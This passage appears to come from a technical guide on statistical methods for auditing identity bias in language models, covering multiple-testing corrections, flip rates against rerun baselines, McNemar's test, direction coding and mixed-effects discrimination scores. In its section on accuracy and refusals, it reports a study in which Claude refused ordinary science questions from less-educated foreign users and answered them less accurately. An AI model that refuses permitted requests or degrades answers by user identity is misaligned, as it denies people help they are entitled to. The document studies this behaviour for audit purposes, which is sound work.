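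This is a reasonable choice from the user's point of view, since everyone gets the same answer. But it makes the score depend on how many easy questions are on the list. With 60 uncertain questions and a power of 50% on each, an auditor can expect 30 significant differences and a score of 50%. Adding 40 questions to which the model always says "yes" lowers the expected score to 30%.

The Oxford researchers selected questions for uncertainty only in the medical and legal domains. A high medical score may therefore partly reflect the selection, and it describes the selected questions better than those patients usually ask. Similarly, Qwen3's higher scores on political and benefits questions could mean that it reacts more to identity, or that Llama3 was nearly certain of more of its answers. Readers would need to know how many regressions failed for each model to tell which.

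Picking uncertain questions still makes sense if the aim is to find out whether a model reacts to identity at all, because a small influence is most likely to change the answers to those questions.

### Correcting for many tests

The simplest correction for multiple testing, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 100 questions, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.0005. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but misses many real effects.

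Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed a more lenient standard. They accept some false alarms as long as these make up a small share of the hits. The false discovery rate is the expected value of that share, which they set to zero when there are no hits. Their procedure for keeping it at or below 5% has four steps:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
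2. Give each one its own limit: its rank × 0.05 / the number of tests.
3. Start with the largest p-value and work down until one is at or below its limit.
4. Count that p-value and all the smaller ones as significant.

They tried it on a trial of two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart attack patients, which compared the treatments on 15 outcomes:

| Rank | p-value | Limit | At or below the limit? |
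|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0033 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0067 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.0019 | 0.0100 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.0095 | 0.0133 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.0201 | 0.0167 | No |
| 6 | 0.0278 | 0.0200 | No |
| 7 | 0.0298 | 0.0233 | No |
| 8 | 0.0344 | 0.0267 | No |
| 9 | 0.0459 | 0.0300 | No |
| 10 to 15 | 0.3240 to 1.0000 | 0.0333 to 0.0500 | No |

Nine of the 15 p-values are below 0.05, but only four remain significant under the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The fourth is for a reduction in deaths, a result emphasized in the trial's conclusions. Only the first three are below Bonferroni's limit of 0.0033. If these p-values came from 15 questions in an identity audit, the sensitivity score would be 60% without correction, 27% with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure and 20% with Bonferroni's.

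Because the search in step 3 starts from the largest p-value, a p-value can count as significant even if it is above its own limit, as long as a larger one is within its limit. Benjamini and Hochberg proved that the procedure works for independent tests. Statisticians later extended the proof to some kinds of positive dependence, and a stricter version of the procedure works for all other kinds of dependence.

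Correction removes the largest share of significant results where the score is lowest. If 40 of 100 p-values are at or below 0.02, all 40 remain significant, because the limit for rank 40 is exactly 0.02. If only ten are below 0.05, the tenth must be at or below 0.005 for all ten to remain significant. An auditor who applied the procedure to the Oxford results would therefore probably lose a larger share of the significant results for non-binary users than for Black users or women.

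Controlling the false discovery rate does not make the scores of different groups comparable. Tests on a small group still have less power than tests on a large one, and the limit for each question now depends on the other questions too. A question with a p-value of 0.02 counts as significant if 39 questions in its domain have smaller p-values. If only nine do, its limit is 0.005 and it will probably not count. *A note on the false discovery rate and inconsistent comparisons* (2008) warns geneticists about this problem. It advises caution in using the false discovery rate to compare experiments, and recommends reporting other measures beside it, including standard errors.

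Trivial effects also remain significant after correction if the evidence for them is strong. Neplenbroek and colleagues used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure when they reproduced the Oxford evaluation with three other models and a second set of conversations. They averaged the answers to 50 questions in each domain, rather than testing each question separately, then averaged again over each participant's conversations and corrected across models, domains and identity categories. Many differences between groups were still significant. But in the four yes/no domains, the significant differences between the most distinct groups averaged only 0.75 to 2.52 percentage points, depending on the domain. The largest was 4.92 points, so the difference was at most about 2.5 questions out of 50. Differences between individual conversations could be as large as 50 points.

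### Estimating how many questions are unaffected

Rather than asking which questions are affected, an auditor can estimate how many are. Storey (2002) proposed a way to do this from the large p-values, which most researchers ignore. When there is no effect, a p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. When there is a strong effect, it is nearly always small. Most p-values above some cut-off λ, such as 0.5, should therefore belong to unaffected questions:

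estimated share unaffected = (number of p-values above λ) / [(1 − λ) × number of questions]

Suppose 30 of 100 questions have p-values above 0.5. About half of the unaffected questions should have p-values that high, which suggests that about 60 questions are unaffected and about 40 are affected.

Some affected questions also have large p-values, especially if power is low, so the method tends to overestimate the share unaffected. For the earlier model, with an effect of 0.02 on every question and 100 conversations per group, about 21% of p-values would be above 0.5, which gives an estimate of 42% unaffected and 58% affected. All of the questions are actually affected, but 58% is much closer than the sensitivity score of 29%. With 1,000 conversations per group, the estimate would be very close to 100%.

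As *Estimating the Proportion of True Null Hypotheses for Multiple Comparisons* explains, setting the cut-off λ close to 1 reduces the bias, but leaves so few p-values above it that the estimate becomes erratic. With few questions, the estimate is erratic at any λ. In the simulations in *Control procedures and estimators of the false discovery rate*, Storey's estimates varied widely when there were few tests, and when the effects were weak they were too high on average even with more tests. Correlated p-values add to the uncertainty. With 100 questions and shared conversations, the lower bound from shuffled labels is the safer figure to report, and Storey's estimate gives a rough idea of how much higher the true number might be.

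### What reviewers of medical research learned

Researchers who combine the results of many studies encountered the same problems decades ago. They used to review a subject by vote counting, which meant sorting the studies into those with a significant positive result, those with a significant negative result and those with neither, then taking the largest category as the conclusion. Hedges and Olkin published a critique in 1980. A lecture by Viechtbauer (2016) summarises their best-known result, that when studies have low power, vote counting becomes less likely to find a true effect as the number of studies grows.

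The power calculation above shows why this happens. Suppose there is a real effect and each study has a 29% chance of detecting it. With ten independent studies, there is about a 4% chance that a majority will be significant. With 50, the chance is below 0.1%, because the share of significant studies tends to get closer to 29% as studies are added. A reviewer who goes by the majority therefore becomes more confident, wrongly, that there is no effect.

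The Cochrane Handbook, a standard guide to reviewing medical research, calls vote counting by significance "unacceptable". In its chapter *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, McKenzie and Brennan (2024) imagine two studies that estimate exactly the same effect, but only one is large enough for its result to be significant. A vote count records one success and one failure. It also gives no information about the size of the effect.

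A sensitivity score is like a vote count in a research review, except that it counts questions with a significant difference instead of studies with a significant result. Reviewers used vote counts to decide whether a treatment worked, while auditors may be interested in the share of questions itself. But both counts depend on statistical power, and neither measures how large the effects are.

The Handbook allows some other methods when the studies don't report enough detail for a proper average:

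- Reviewers can describe the estimated effects by their median and range.
- They can count how many effects point each way, regardless of significance, and test whether the split differs from half and half.
- They can combine the p-values into a single test of whether there is an effect in at least one study, which is much the same as testing Fisher's hypothesis of no effect anywhere.

Auditors need these substitutes less than medical reviewers, who often have only what a journal printed. An auditor has the estimate and standard error for every question and can publish both. Bushman and Wang (2009), in *Vote-Counting Procedures In Meta-Analysis*, recommend using vote counts alone only when no study provides enough information to calculate an effect size.

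### What the count is good for

The main advantage of the sensitivity score is that it doesn't require coding the direction of each answer. To compute a bias coefficient, an auditor has to decide whether advice to see a doctor is good for the user, though an unnecessary visit takes time and money. For political questions, someone has to label each "yes" as liberal or conservative. A wrong label could distort the bias coefficient but wouldn't change the sensitivity score.

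The score also detects effects that cancel out in an average. Even McKenzie and Brennan, who strongly prefer averages to vote counts, warn that an average can mislead when some effects are harmful and others beneficial. Counting the directions of effects, one of the alternatives they accept, has the same weakness. If identity raised the probability of "yes" on 50 questions and lowered it on another 50, the directions would be evenly split, but with enough data the sensitivity score would be close to 100%.

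Finally, the tests behind the score produce a list of questions that a developer can examine one by one. Benjamini and Hochberg discussed this kind of use in screening, such as testing chemicals that might become drugs. Researchers want as many leads as possible, but too many false ones would burden the follow-up. An auditor can retest the flagged questions with conversations from new people. A question that is truly unaffected has only a 2.5% chance of being significant again in the same direction.

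## Separating identity effects from run-to-run variation

The flip rate is a simpler alternative to the sensitivity score. An auditor asks each question once with each identity cue, and the flip rate is the share of cases in which the answer changes. It needs no regression or direction coding, and a result such as "the advice changed in 20% of cases when the patient's race changed" is easy to understand.

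However, chatbots normally pick their words at random according to the model's probabilities, so an answer can also change when the prompt doesn't. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave a model the same case notes twice, including the patient's description and signs of heart damage. It recommended intensive care only once. If the two prompts had given different races, an auditor would have counted the change as a flip.

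A flip rate is hard to interpret without the rerun baseline, which is the share of cases in which the answer changes when the auditor runs the identical prompt again. Bellibatlu and colleagues call this baseline the instability floor.

### An effect adds only its square

Let p be the probability of "yes" for a reference user and p′ the probability for a user from the group under study. Two runs with the reference cue disagree if the first gives "yes" and the second "no", or the other way round. The chance of this is 2p(1 − p), which is the rerun baseline for the reference cue. The baseline for the other cue is 2p′(1 − p′). If the auditor runs each cue once, then

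expected flip rate = p(1 − p′) + p′(1 − p)

The average of the two baselines is p(1 − p) + p′(1 − p′). Subtracting it from the expected flip rate leaves p² − 2pp′ + p′², or (p′ − p)². Since p′ − p is the question-level effect d_q, this gives the result that Bellibatlu and colleagues derive:

expected flip rate = average of the two rerun baselines + d_q²

Suppose the probability of "yes" is 0.5 for one group and 0.6 for the other. The baseline flip rates within each group are 0.50 and 0.48, which average 0.49. The expected flip rate between the groups is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.50. An effect of ten percentage points therefore raises the flip rate by only one point.

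A flip rate close to the baseline is therefore weak evidence that identity has no effect. An auditor would need about 20,000 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting that one-point excess, even if the baseline were known exactly. An auditor who instead compared how often the two groups get "yes" could detect the same effect with about 400 comparisons.

The baseline has to come from both cues. Many auditors would measure it only for reference users, but then the gap between flip rate and baseline is d_q(1 − 2p), which can be positive, zero or negative. The effect is ten points in every row of this table:

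| Probability of "yes", reference user | Probability of "yes", other user | Expected flip rate | Baseline, reference cue only | Average of both baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 26% | 18% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 50% | 50% | 49% |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 38% | 42% | 37% |

In the last row, the model answers the second group more consistently than the reference group, so the flip rate is below the reference baseline even though the user's identity affects the answers.

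Over many questions, the excess of the flip rate over the baseline is the average of the squared effects. As the opening section showed, that average equals the square of the average effect plus the square of the spread:

average flip rate − average rerun baseline = b² + t²

The four invented questions from that section have an average rerun baseline of 46.1% and an expected flip rate of 46.8%. The excess is 0.00625, and all of it comes from the spread because b is zero. If the auditor recodes the answers as favourable and unfavourable, b and t change, but b² + t² is still 0.00625.

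So the flip rate, like the sensitivity score, detects effects that cancel out and doesn't depend on direction coding. It also can't separate b from t. An excess of one percentage point could come from a ten-point shift in the same direction on every question, ten-point shifts in opposite directions on different questions, or a 50-point shift on one question in 25.

### How large the baseline is

Bellibatlu and colleagues measured baseline run-to-run variation in a simulated clinical agent, a language model that judges how urgent a patient's case is, orders tests, receives fixed results, decides whether to admit the patient, prescribes, and writes up the case. They ran each of 16 invented cases ten times without changing the patient description, which took 800 model calls, and recorded six yes/no actions per run.

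Ten runs make 45 pairs. If k of the ten runs give "yes", then k(10 − k) of the pairs disagree, so seven "yes" answers produce 21 disagreeing pairs, a baseline of 47%. For the main model, 374 of 4,320 pairs disagreed, or 8.7% (95% confidence interval 5.6% to 11.7%). The rate was lowest for escalation to intensive care, at 2.2%, and highest for controlled-substance caution, a warning about prescribing drugs such as opioids, at 17.9%. The prompt gave no criteria for this warning, so part of the variation may come from a vague question.

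The researchers then tested five more models on the same cases. The calling software reported the model names in the first two rows, and the researchers could not confirm them.

| Model | Rerun baseline, all actions | Least consistent action |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (main model) | 8.7% | Controlled-substance caution, 17.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6.7% | Controlled-substance caution, 20.0% |
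| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.5% | High urgency, 43.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 9.5% | High urgency, 26.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.5% | Controlled-substance caution, 10.4% |
| Phi-3 mini | 23.7% | Referral, 44.4% |

The baseline for a yes/no answer can't exceed 50%, the value for a coin toss, so Phi-3 mini's referrals and Llama's urgency ratings were close to random on many cases. Mistral's referral decisions never changed. The two smallest models of known size, Qwen3 4B and Phi-3 mini, had the lowest and highest baselines. An auditor therefore can't use a baseline measured on another model, or on another action by the same model.

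A few cases are not enough to estimate run-to-run variation. On the main model, 75 of the 96 combinations of case and action came out the same way in all ten runs, and the other 21 produced all the disagreement. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how many such borderline decisions the auditor happens to include. An earlier attempt with only four cases gave 13.6% instead of 8.7%.

A small pilot showed how easily run-to-run variation can be mistaken for bias. The researchers ran four cases once under each of several patient descriptions and compared the six actions in each case, making 24 comparisons per description. Changing the patient from the reference description to a Black woman on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, changed six of the 24 actions. Repeating the reference description word for word changed five. The other four demographic descriptions changed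 four, three, one and zero. The repeat was an imperfect check, because the model had refused one of the reference prompts and the researchers had reissued it with extra wording. They draw no conclusion about bias from the pilot.

### Temperature 0 and majority votes

Setting the temperature to 0 makes the model always pick its most probable next word, which should remove the random variation. It did so for three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer, but for Phi-3 mini the baseline fell from 23.8% to 2.7% on the cases with complete data. The baseline for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which they ran through the cloud provider Groq, fell from 10.0% at temperature 1 to 2.4% at temperature 0.

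The remaining variation on hosted models probably comes from the servers. They process many users' requests together, and tiny rounding errors depend on which requests share a batch. When two answers are almost equally probable, a rounding error can change which one the model gives.

Temperature 0 also changes what the audit measures, because a shift in an answer's probability from 0.49 to 0.51 flips the answer every time, while a shift from 0.55 to 0.95 never does. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026), an audit of how models allocate medical care between two people, found a similar discrepancy when it counted an answer as changed only if its probability crossed 0.5. Information about who was a caregiver shifted DeepSeek V4 Flash's probabilities more than any other attribute shifted those of any model tested, but it flipped only 19% of DeepSeek's choices, compared with 81% of GPT-5-mini's.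 DeepSeek's probabilities often started further from 0.5, so even large shifts didn't cross it.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Evan Miller of Anthropic advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. One of his examples uses true/false questions whose probabilities of a correct answer are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Setting the temperature to 0 removes the noise within each question, but it also turns every probability into 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions.

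Another option is to ask each question five times and take the majority answer. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that this lowered the baseline on the main clinical model from 8.7% to 5.3%, a 39% reduction (95% confidence interval 18% to 64%). On the four local models, the reduction ranged from 8% to 47%.

Majority voting does little to reduce run-to-run variation where it is largest, in decisions where the model's probability of saying "yes" is near 0.5. If the probability is 0.9, a majority of five says "yes" with probability 0.99, and the baseline rate of disagreement between runs falls from 18% to about 2%. If the probability is 0.6, the majority says "yes" with probability 0.68, and the baseline falls only from 48% to 43%. At 0.5, voting has no effect. An audit of majority votes also doesn't measure what most users see, since few ask a chatbot the same question five times.

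### How to report a flip rate

Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend a procedure with four steps:

1. Run every version of the prompt several times on the same cases. Mix the versions in random order, record the times, and change nothing between runs of the same version.
2. Report the baseline separately for each action.
3. Give each flip rate beside the baselines for both versions that it compares, and treat a flip rate within the baseline as inconclusive. Test the overall direction of the changes with a signed paired test, and estimate effects on individual cases only from repeated runs.
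4. State the temperature and other settings, and audit the model with the settings that its users will have.

The random order matters because providers can update a hosted model without notice. If an auditor ran all the prompts about men on Monday and all those about women on Friday, an update in between could look like a gender effect. The fourth step rules out testing a model at temperature 0 if it will sample its answers in use. It also requires repeating the measurement whenever the provider may have changed the model.

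### Testing the direction of the changes

The signed paired test in step 3 is McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes/no data. It uses only the questions on which the two answers differ. If identity has no effect on any question, a change from "no" to "yes" is as likely as a change from "yes" to "no", so the changes should split between the two directions like tosses of a fair coin.

Suppose 20 of 100 answers change when the user is a woman instead of a man. If 15 of them change from "no" to "yes" and 5 from "yes" to "no", the p-value is 0.04. If the split is 12 to 8, the p-value is 0.50, although the flip rate is still 20%. The test also needs a minimum number of changes to reach significance. Five changes all in the same direction give a p-value of 0.06, so the pilot's four cases could not have produced a significant result.

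McNemar's test doesn't need a rerun baseline, and one answer per cue is enough. It is also far more sensitive to a consistent effect than the flip rate. The probability of a change from "no" to "yes" minus the probability of a change from "yes" to "no" is

p′(1 − p) − p(1 − p′) = p′ − p = d_q

An effect of ten percentage points thus creates an imbalance of ten points, rather than an excess of one point. Averaged over questions, the imbalance is b, so the test, like any other test of the average effect, misses effects that cancel across questions. It also requires direction coding unless "yes" means the same thing in every question, as it does when every case asks whether to prescribe an opioid.

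Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated this blind spot 2,000 times for each combination of effect and number of cases, using response rates from their main model and one run per cue.

| True effect | Average flip rate, 300 cases | Significant with 100 cases | Significant with 300 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 1.3% | 2.9% |
| +10 points on every case | 12.2% | 44.2% | 94.4% |
| +10 points on half, −10 on the other half | 11.7% | 2.1% | 5.2% |

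With 300 cases, the test nearly always detected the consistent effect but hardly ever detected effects of the same size that pointed in opposite directions.

Repeated runs can reveal those opposing effects. Suppose a model says "yes" in seven of ten runs for a reference user and in four of ten for another user. Comparing every run for one user with every run for the other gives 100 pairs, of which 54% disagree. Among pairs of runs for the same user, 47% disagree for the first and 53% for the second, an average of 50%. The excess disagreement between users, 0.04, estimates the squared gap between their underlying "yes" rates. Squaring the observed gap of 0.3 gives 0.09, but this method overestimates on average because chance alone creates some gap between two sets of ten runs.

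The excess for one question is a very rough estimate and can be negative, but its average over many questions estimates b² + t². Subtracting the square of the average effect leaves an estimate of t².

Free-text answers rarely repeat word for word, so auditors can't just count how many change. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) proposes drawing several responses to each version of the prompt and measuring how similar they are in meaning. The auditor then tests the difference by shuffling the responses between the two versions, as with the identity labels in the previous section. A significant result shows that the meaning shifted, at least by the chosen similarity measure.

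### A flip rate without a baseline

In a review of earlier clinical audits, Young and Matthews (2026) point out that most published flip rates come without a baseline (*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*). *Beyond Accuracy* (Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) is an example. The study gave six models 150 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, which is modeled on the US medical licensing exam. Each model answered every question once as written and once with each of six prefixes, which described a male or female patient who was White, Black or Hispanic. The answer with the prefix differed from the answer without it in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons (20.3%).

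The models ran at temperature 0.7, so some answers would have changed even without the prefixes. With more than two options, the rerun baseline is 1 minus the sum of the squared option probabilities, and an effect adds half the sum of the squared changes in those probabilities. If a model chooses one of five options 90% of the time and splits the rest evenly among the other four, its baseline is about 19%. Models this consistent would produce nearly all of the 20.3% even if the prefixes had no effect. If the models instead almost always repeated their answers, the prefixes would account for nearly all of it.

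Deb Purkayastha and colleagues recorded ten repeated runs per question, which could help separate identity effects from run-to-run variation, but their paper reports no rerun baseline from them. It does give a flip rate for each model, from 16.0% for Google's MedGemma 27B to 59.3% for OpenBioLLM 8B. These rates average 36%, while the overall figure is 20.3%. Each model contributed the same number of comparisons to the overall figure, so it seems to measure something different from the per-model rates.

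The prefixes changed more than the patient's race and sex. When a question did not open with the patient's age, the software set it to 45. One prompt introduced a 45-year-old white man and then described a 25-year-old woman with double vision. The researchers acknowledge the problem and call the exercise a stress test. They also compared answers with each prefix to answers with no prefix, so a model that reacted only to the extra sentence would have a high flip rate even if it gave all six groups identical answers.

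All six comparisons for a question also share the same no-prefix answer. If that answer is unusual, it could produce six changes. This doesn't alter the expected flip rate, but it makes the result less certain than 5,400 independent comparisons would. It also weakens the evidence on direction. For MedGemma, an automated classification labelled 47 of 68 changes as moves towards more aggressive treatment. That imbalance is stronger evidence of a real effect than the flip rate is, but several of the 47 changes could come from the same question.

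Other effects are too large for rerun variation to explain. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) tested how far influences in the prompt shift models' choices. On triage questions, the influences moved the share of answers favouring one side by 15.0 percentage points on average, while rerunning the uninfluenced prompts moved it by 1.1 points. The researchers asked each question eight times and compared shares of answers, so these figures grow in proportion to the effect, not its square.

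### Recording probabilities instead of answers

An auditor who can read the probability of "yes" directly, as Kearney and colleagues did, avoids sampling noise. Miller recommends this whenever the model answers without reasoning first. If the model does reason first, the probability of "yes" depends on the reasoning it wrote in that run, so the auditor has to run it several times and average the results.

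The gain in precision can be large. If an auditor asks Q questions K times with each cue, the variance of the estimated average effect is

(t² + average rerun baseline / K) / Q

For 100 questions like the four invented ones, the standard error is 6.8 percentage points with one run per cue, 2.3 points with ten runs and 0.8 points with recorded probabilities. The remaining 0.8 points come from the choice of questions, since another 100 would have somewhat different effects. Wang (2025) calls this data noise in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* and notes that it matters only if the auditor wants to draw conclusions beyond the questions on the list.

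Probabilities can also reveal effects that don't show in the chosen answers. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, audited twelve automated decision models, which choose from a fixed set of options. One commercial model, Jev, chose the equivalent of "can't answer" on 99.5% of questions that lacked the information to decide. When asked whether a judge or a line cook spoke proper English, it gave "can't answer" a probability of 0.64, the judge 0.36 and the cook 0.00. Across all eleven categories of question, the probability Jev gave to named groups leaned towards the stereotype.

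But even a precisely measured probability applies only to one prompt. Mozo Quesada and colleagues reran most of their models with the requests in a different random order, and only 0.52% of about 1.2 million decisions changed. When they swapped the first two answer options, between 0% and 72.6% of decisions changed, depending on the model and the category. A model called Laya was asked whether poor or rich people in a neighbourhood used drugs. It gave "poor people" a probability of 0.83 when that option came first, and "rich people" 0.84 when the order was reversed.

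An auditor who used only the first order would have recorded a strong stereotype about poor people, and rerunning the prompt would have given the same result. The wording of a question can mislead auditors in the same way, as can, in the Oxford audit, the subject of the conversation before it. To measure this kind of variation, auditors have to ask each question in several forms with every identity cue and check whether the difference between groups is larger than the difference between forms.

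## Estimating one coefficient across all questions

A bias coefficient averages over many questions, so an auditor must first decide which answer to count for each question. In the Oxford medical questions, "yes" is advice to see a doctor if the user asked whether to go, but advice to stay home if they asked whether to treat the symptom themselves. If a model recommends seeing a doctor to women more often than to men, it will say "yes" to women more often when they ask about seeing a doctor and less often when they ask about home treatment. These two effects would tend to cancel if the auditor averaged the raw probability of "yes".

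Direction coding prevents this. These are some of the questions that Kearney and colleagues had to code:

| Domain | What the user asks | What "yes" means |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | Should I go to the emergency room? | Seek care |
| Medical | Should I ignore the symptom? | Don't seek care |
| Legal | Can I stop my employer tracking my phone? | Favours the user |
| Benefits | Could anything disqualify me from this benefit? | Not eligible |
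| Political | Do humans cause climate change? | Liberal answer |

### What coding errors do

Suppose identity raises the probability of the favourable answer by b on average, and the auditor miscodes a share m of the questions at random. Each miscoded question enters the average with the wrong sign, so

expected measured effect = (1 − 2m) × b

If the auditor codes the wrong sign for 10 of 100 questions, an average effect of two percentage points is estimated as 1.6. If half the signs are wrong, the expected estimate is zero. Wrong signs also make the effects look more varied than they are. If identity raised the probability by exactly two points on every question, ten coding errors would produce an apparent standard deviation of 1.2 points.

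Coding errors that aren't random can instead raise the measured average. Suppose women get the favourable answer two points more often on 90 questions and two points less often on the other 10. The true average is 1.6 points. If the auditor miscodes those 10 questions, the measured average rises to 2.0. This could happen if someone adjusted the coding after seeing the results, so it is safer to set the codes beforehand.

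An unbalanced list of questions can produce a nonzero bias coefficient even when every answer is coded correctly. Suppose "yes" is the favourable answer to 70 of 100 questions, and the model says "yes" to women two percentage points more often on every question. Women then appear to get favourable answers 0.8 points more often (70 × 2 − 30 × 2 = 80, divided by 100). With 50 questions of each kind the effect would be zero, which is why the Oxford researchers balanced their lists.

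### Whether the counted answer is better for the user

Consistent coding lets an auditor say that a model sends one group to the doctor more often, but not whether that group gets better advice. The extra visits are wasted and may lead to unnecessary tests if the symptom is minor, but if it is serious, the other group may miss treatment. The Oxford audit measured only consistency, so a positive coefficient for Black users could mean too much caution with Black users, too little with White users, or both.

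The coding of legal answers has a similar problem. An answer that favours the user may be wrong, and a tenant who relies on a right that doesn't exist could lose a dispute. Even a higher salary suggestion could hurt an applicant who asks for more than the employer will pay.

The benefits questions have correct answers, so an auditor can count either "eligible" answers or correct ones, and the choice can change the coefficient. Half of the Oxford benefits questions describe someone who qualifies and half describe someone who doesn't. Suppose a model tells men they are eligible with probability 0.70 when they qualify and 0.30 when they don't, and tells women the same with probabilities 0.68 and 0.28. Counting "eligible" answers gives a coefficient of −2 percentage points. Counting correct answers gives zero, because the model is two points less accurate for women who qualify and two points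 more accurate for women who don't. Someone worried about people missing out on benefits would want the first figure, and someone worried about accuracy would want the second.

### Accuracy and refusals

Auditors can avoid much of this by choosing outcomes with a built-in direction. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, gave three models multiple-choice questions and marked each response as correct, incorrect or a refusal. The answer key sets the direction for each question, and a lower score is plainly worse for the user.

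The researchers used 1,000 science exam questions from the SciQ dataset and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The identity cue was a short biography of the user placed before the question. One experiment used four biographies, two set in the United States and two in Iran. The two biographies for each country differed only in the user's level of education. The researchers also ran every question with no biography.

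| Model | Questions | No biography | US, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, more educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | SciQ | 95.6% | 94.1% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 69.3% |
| Claude Opus | TruthfulQA | 78.2% | 76.5% | 74.1% | 77.4% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4 | SciQ | 96.2% | 95.4% | 96.2% | 96.0% | 95.4% |
| GPT-4 | TruthfulQA | 81.0% | 79.9% | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.2% |
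| Llama 3 8B | SciQ | 88.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 77.0% | 66.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | TruthfulQA | 44.1% | 48.5% | 45.7% | 48.4% | 50.1% |

Claude's accuracy on science questions was 25.5 points lower for the less educated Iranian than for the more educated one. The gap between the two Americans was only 2.4 points. GPT-4 showed no significant differences in this experiment.

Llama's results show why the reference group matters even when the direction is obvious. Compared with no biography, its science score fell by 23 points for the less educated Iranian and by 21 points for the more educated American, so much of the 23-point drop may come from having any biography in the prompt rather than from discrimination. Llama scored higher for the less educated American than for the more educated one.

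Across the study's experiments, Claude also declined to answer more questions from less educated foreign users (10.9%) than from more educated foreign users (3.8%) or when there was no biography (3.6%). GPT-4 and Llama refused less educated foreign users no more often than they did without a biography. Some of the questions Claude refused were about ordinary science. It wouldn't tell one less educated foreign user which day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs on, and suggested talking about fishing or old cars instead. Accuracy was the share of all questions answered correctly, so refusals account for part of the drop in Claude's scores.

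These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also warn that the biographies they generated with a language model were caricatures, which may have exaggerated the results. In one, a less educated Russian introduced himself in broken English and described his village.

An auditor can't measure accuracy on questions that have no answer key, such as many requests for advice and decisions about who should get a loan or a job.

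### Seventy decisions about other people

*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023), an audit at the AI company Anthropic, became an early template for the bias coefficient. The researchers asked Claude 2.0 to make yes/no decisions about invented people, such as whether to approve a mortgage, grant parole or offer a job. The identity cue described the person being judged, who was usually not the user. The statistical problem is the same as in an audit of advice, which is to estimate one number for each group across many different questions.

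The researchers designed the questions so that "yes" would be the good outcome for the person concerned. A language model, instructed to follow this rule, suggested 96 topics and wrote a template for each, with blanks for age, race and gender. The researchers then read all the templates and kept 70. They discarded any that broke the rules, including ones where "yes" was not clearly good for anyone in particular, such as whether a government should issue a weather warning.

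To check that "yes" was the better outcome for the person, three raters judged each of 135 completed questions from 29 of the 70 templates. Their average agreement was 4.83 on a scale from 1 to 5. The raters did not see the other 41 templates. One of the 70 decisions is described as "suspending an account", which would need careful wording for "yes" to be the better outcome.

With nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, each template produced 135 versions, or 9,450 prompts in all. The researchers read the probability of "yes" from the model and converted it to log odds. They preferred log odds because a probability that is already 0.95 has little room to rise, so favourable treatment would barely show. Their regression has the form

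log odds of "yes" to decision q = a + u_q + (c₁ + v_q1) × x₁ + (c₂ + v_q2) × x₂ + … + error

Each x stands for one demographic attribute, such as being Black or female, and a is the typical log odds for the reference person, a 60-year-old white man. As in the mixed model described earlier, u_q is a random intercept and the v_q are random slopes, here one for each attribute. Tamkin and colleagues call the coefficients c discrimination scores. Zero means no average difference, and a positive score means the model favours the group. A score of +1.0 would raise a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, or one of 0.95 to 0.98.

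The scores for Claude 2.0 were positive for women, non-binary people and all the non-white groups, and negative for people over 60. The differences by race and for non-binary people shrank when the prompt gave a name instead of stating the person's identity. With names, the score for Black people was no longer significant. The choice of names may partly explain this, since human raters identified the intended race of the Black names only 58% of the time.

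The researchers also found that the effect for Black people compared with white people was positive on almost every individual decision, so the average represented the whole list fairly. Rewriting the questions in other styles changed the size of the scores but not the overall pattern. Adding a statement that discrimination was illegal, or an instruction to ignore demographics, reduced the average score across attributes to about 0.15, which would raise a probability of 0.50 to 0.54. Claude 2.0 is long obsolete, so these results are weak evidence about current models, but the method remains more useful.

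A simpler calculation gave estimates and error bars very similar to the mixed model's. For each template, the researchers subtracted the reference group's average log odds from another group's average. They then averaged these differences over the 70 templates and calculated the standard error from how much the differences varied between templates.

### Random intercepts and random slopes

Leaving out the random slopes usually changes the estimated average very little, but it can make the standard error far too small. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, explain why with the example of a manufacturer testing which of two cat food recipes cats prefer. Every day for 28 days, an expert feeds a cat one recipe in the morning and the other in the evening. The cats eat an average of 92.9 grams of recipe 1 per meal and 107.2 grams of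 recipe 2. Because the 56 meals come from only seven cats, they are weaker evidence than their number suggests.

Some cats eat more than others at every meal. A random intercept for each cat accounts for this and makes the comparison of recipes more precise. But a cat may also have a favourite recipe. If several of the seven cats happen to like recipe 2, the average will favour it even if cats in general have no preference. Feeding the same seven cats more meals would only measure their tastes more exactly. A random slope lets the preference vary from cat to cat, so the standard error reflects that there were only seven cats.

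In an identity audit, the questions correspond to the cats and the answers to the meals.

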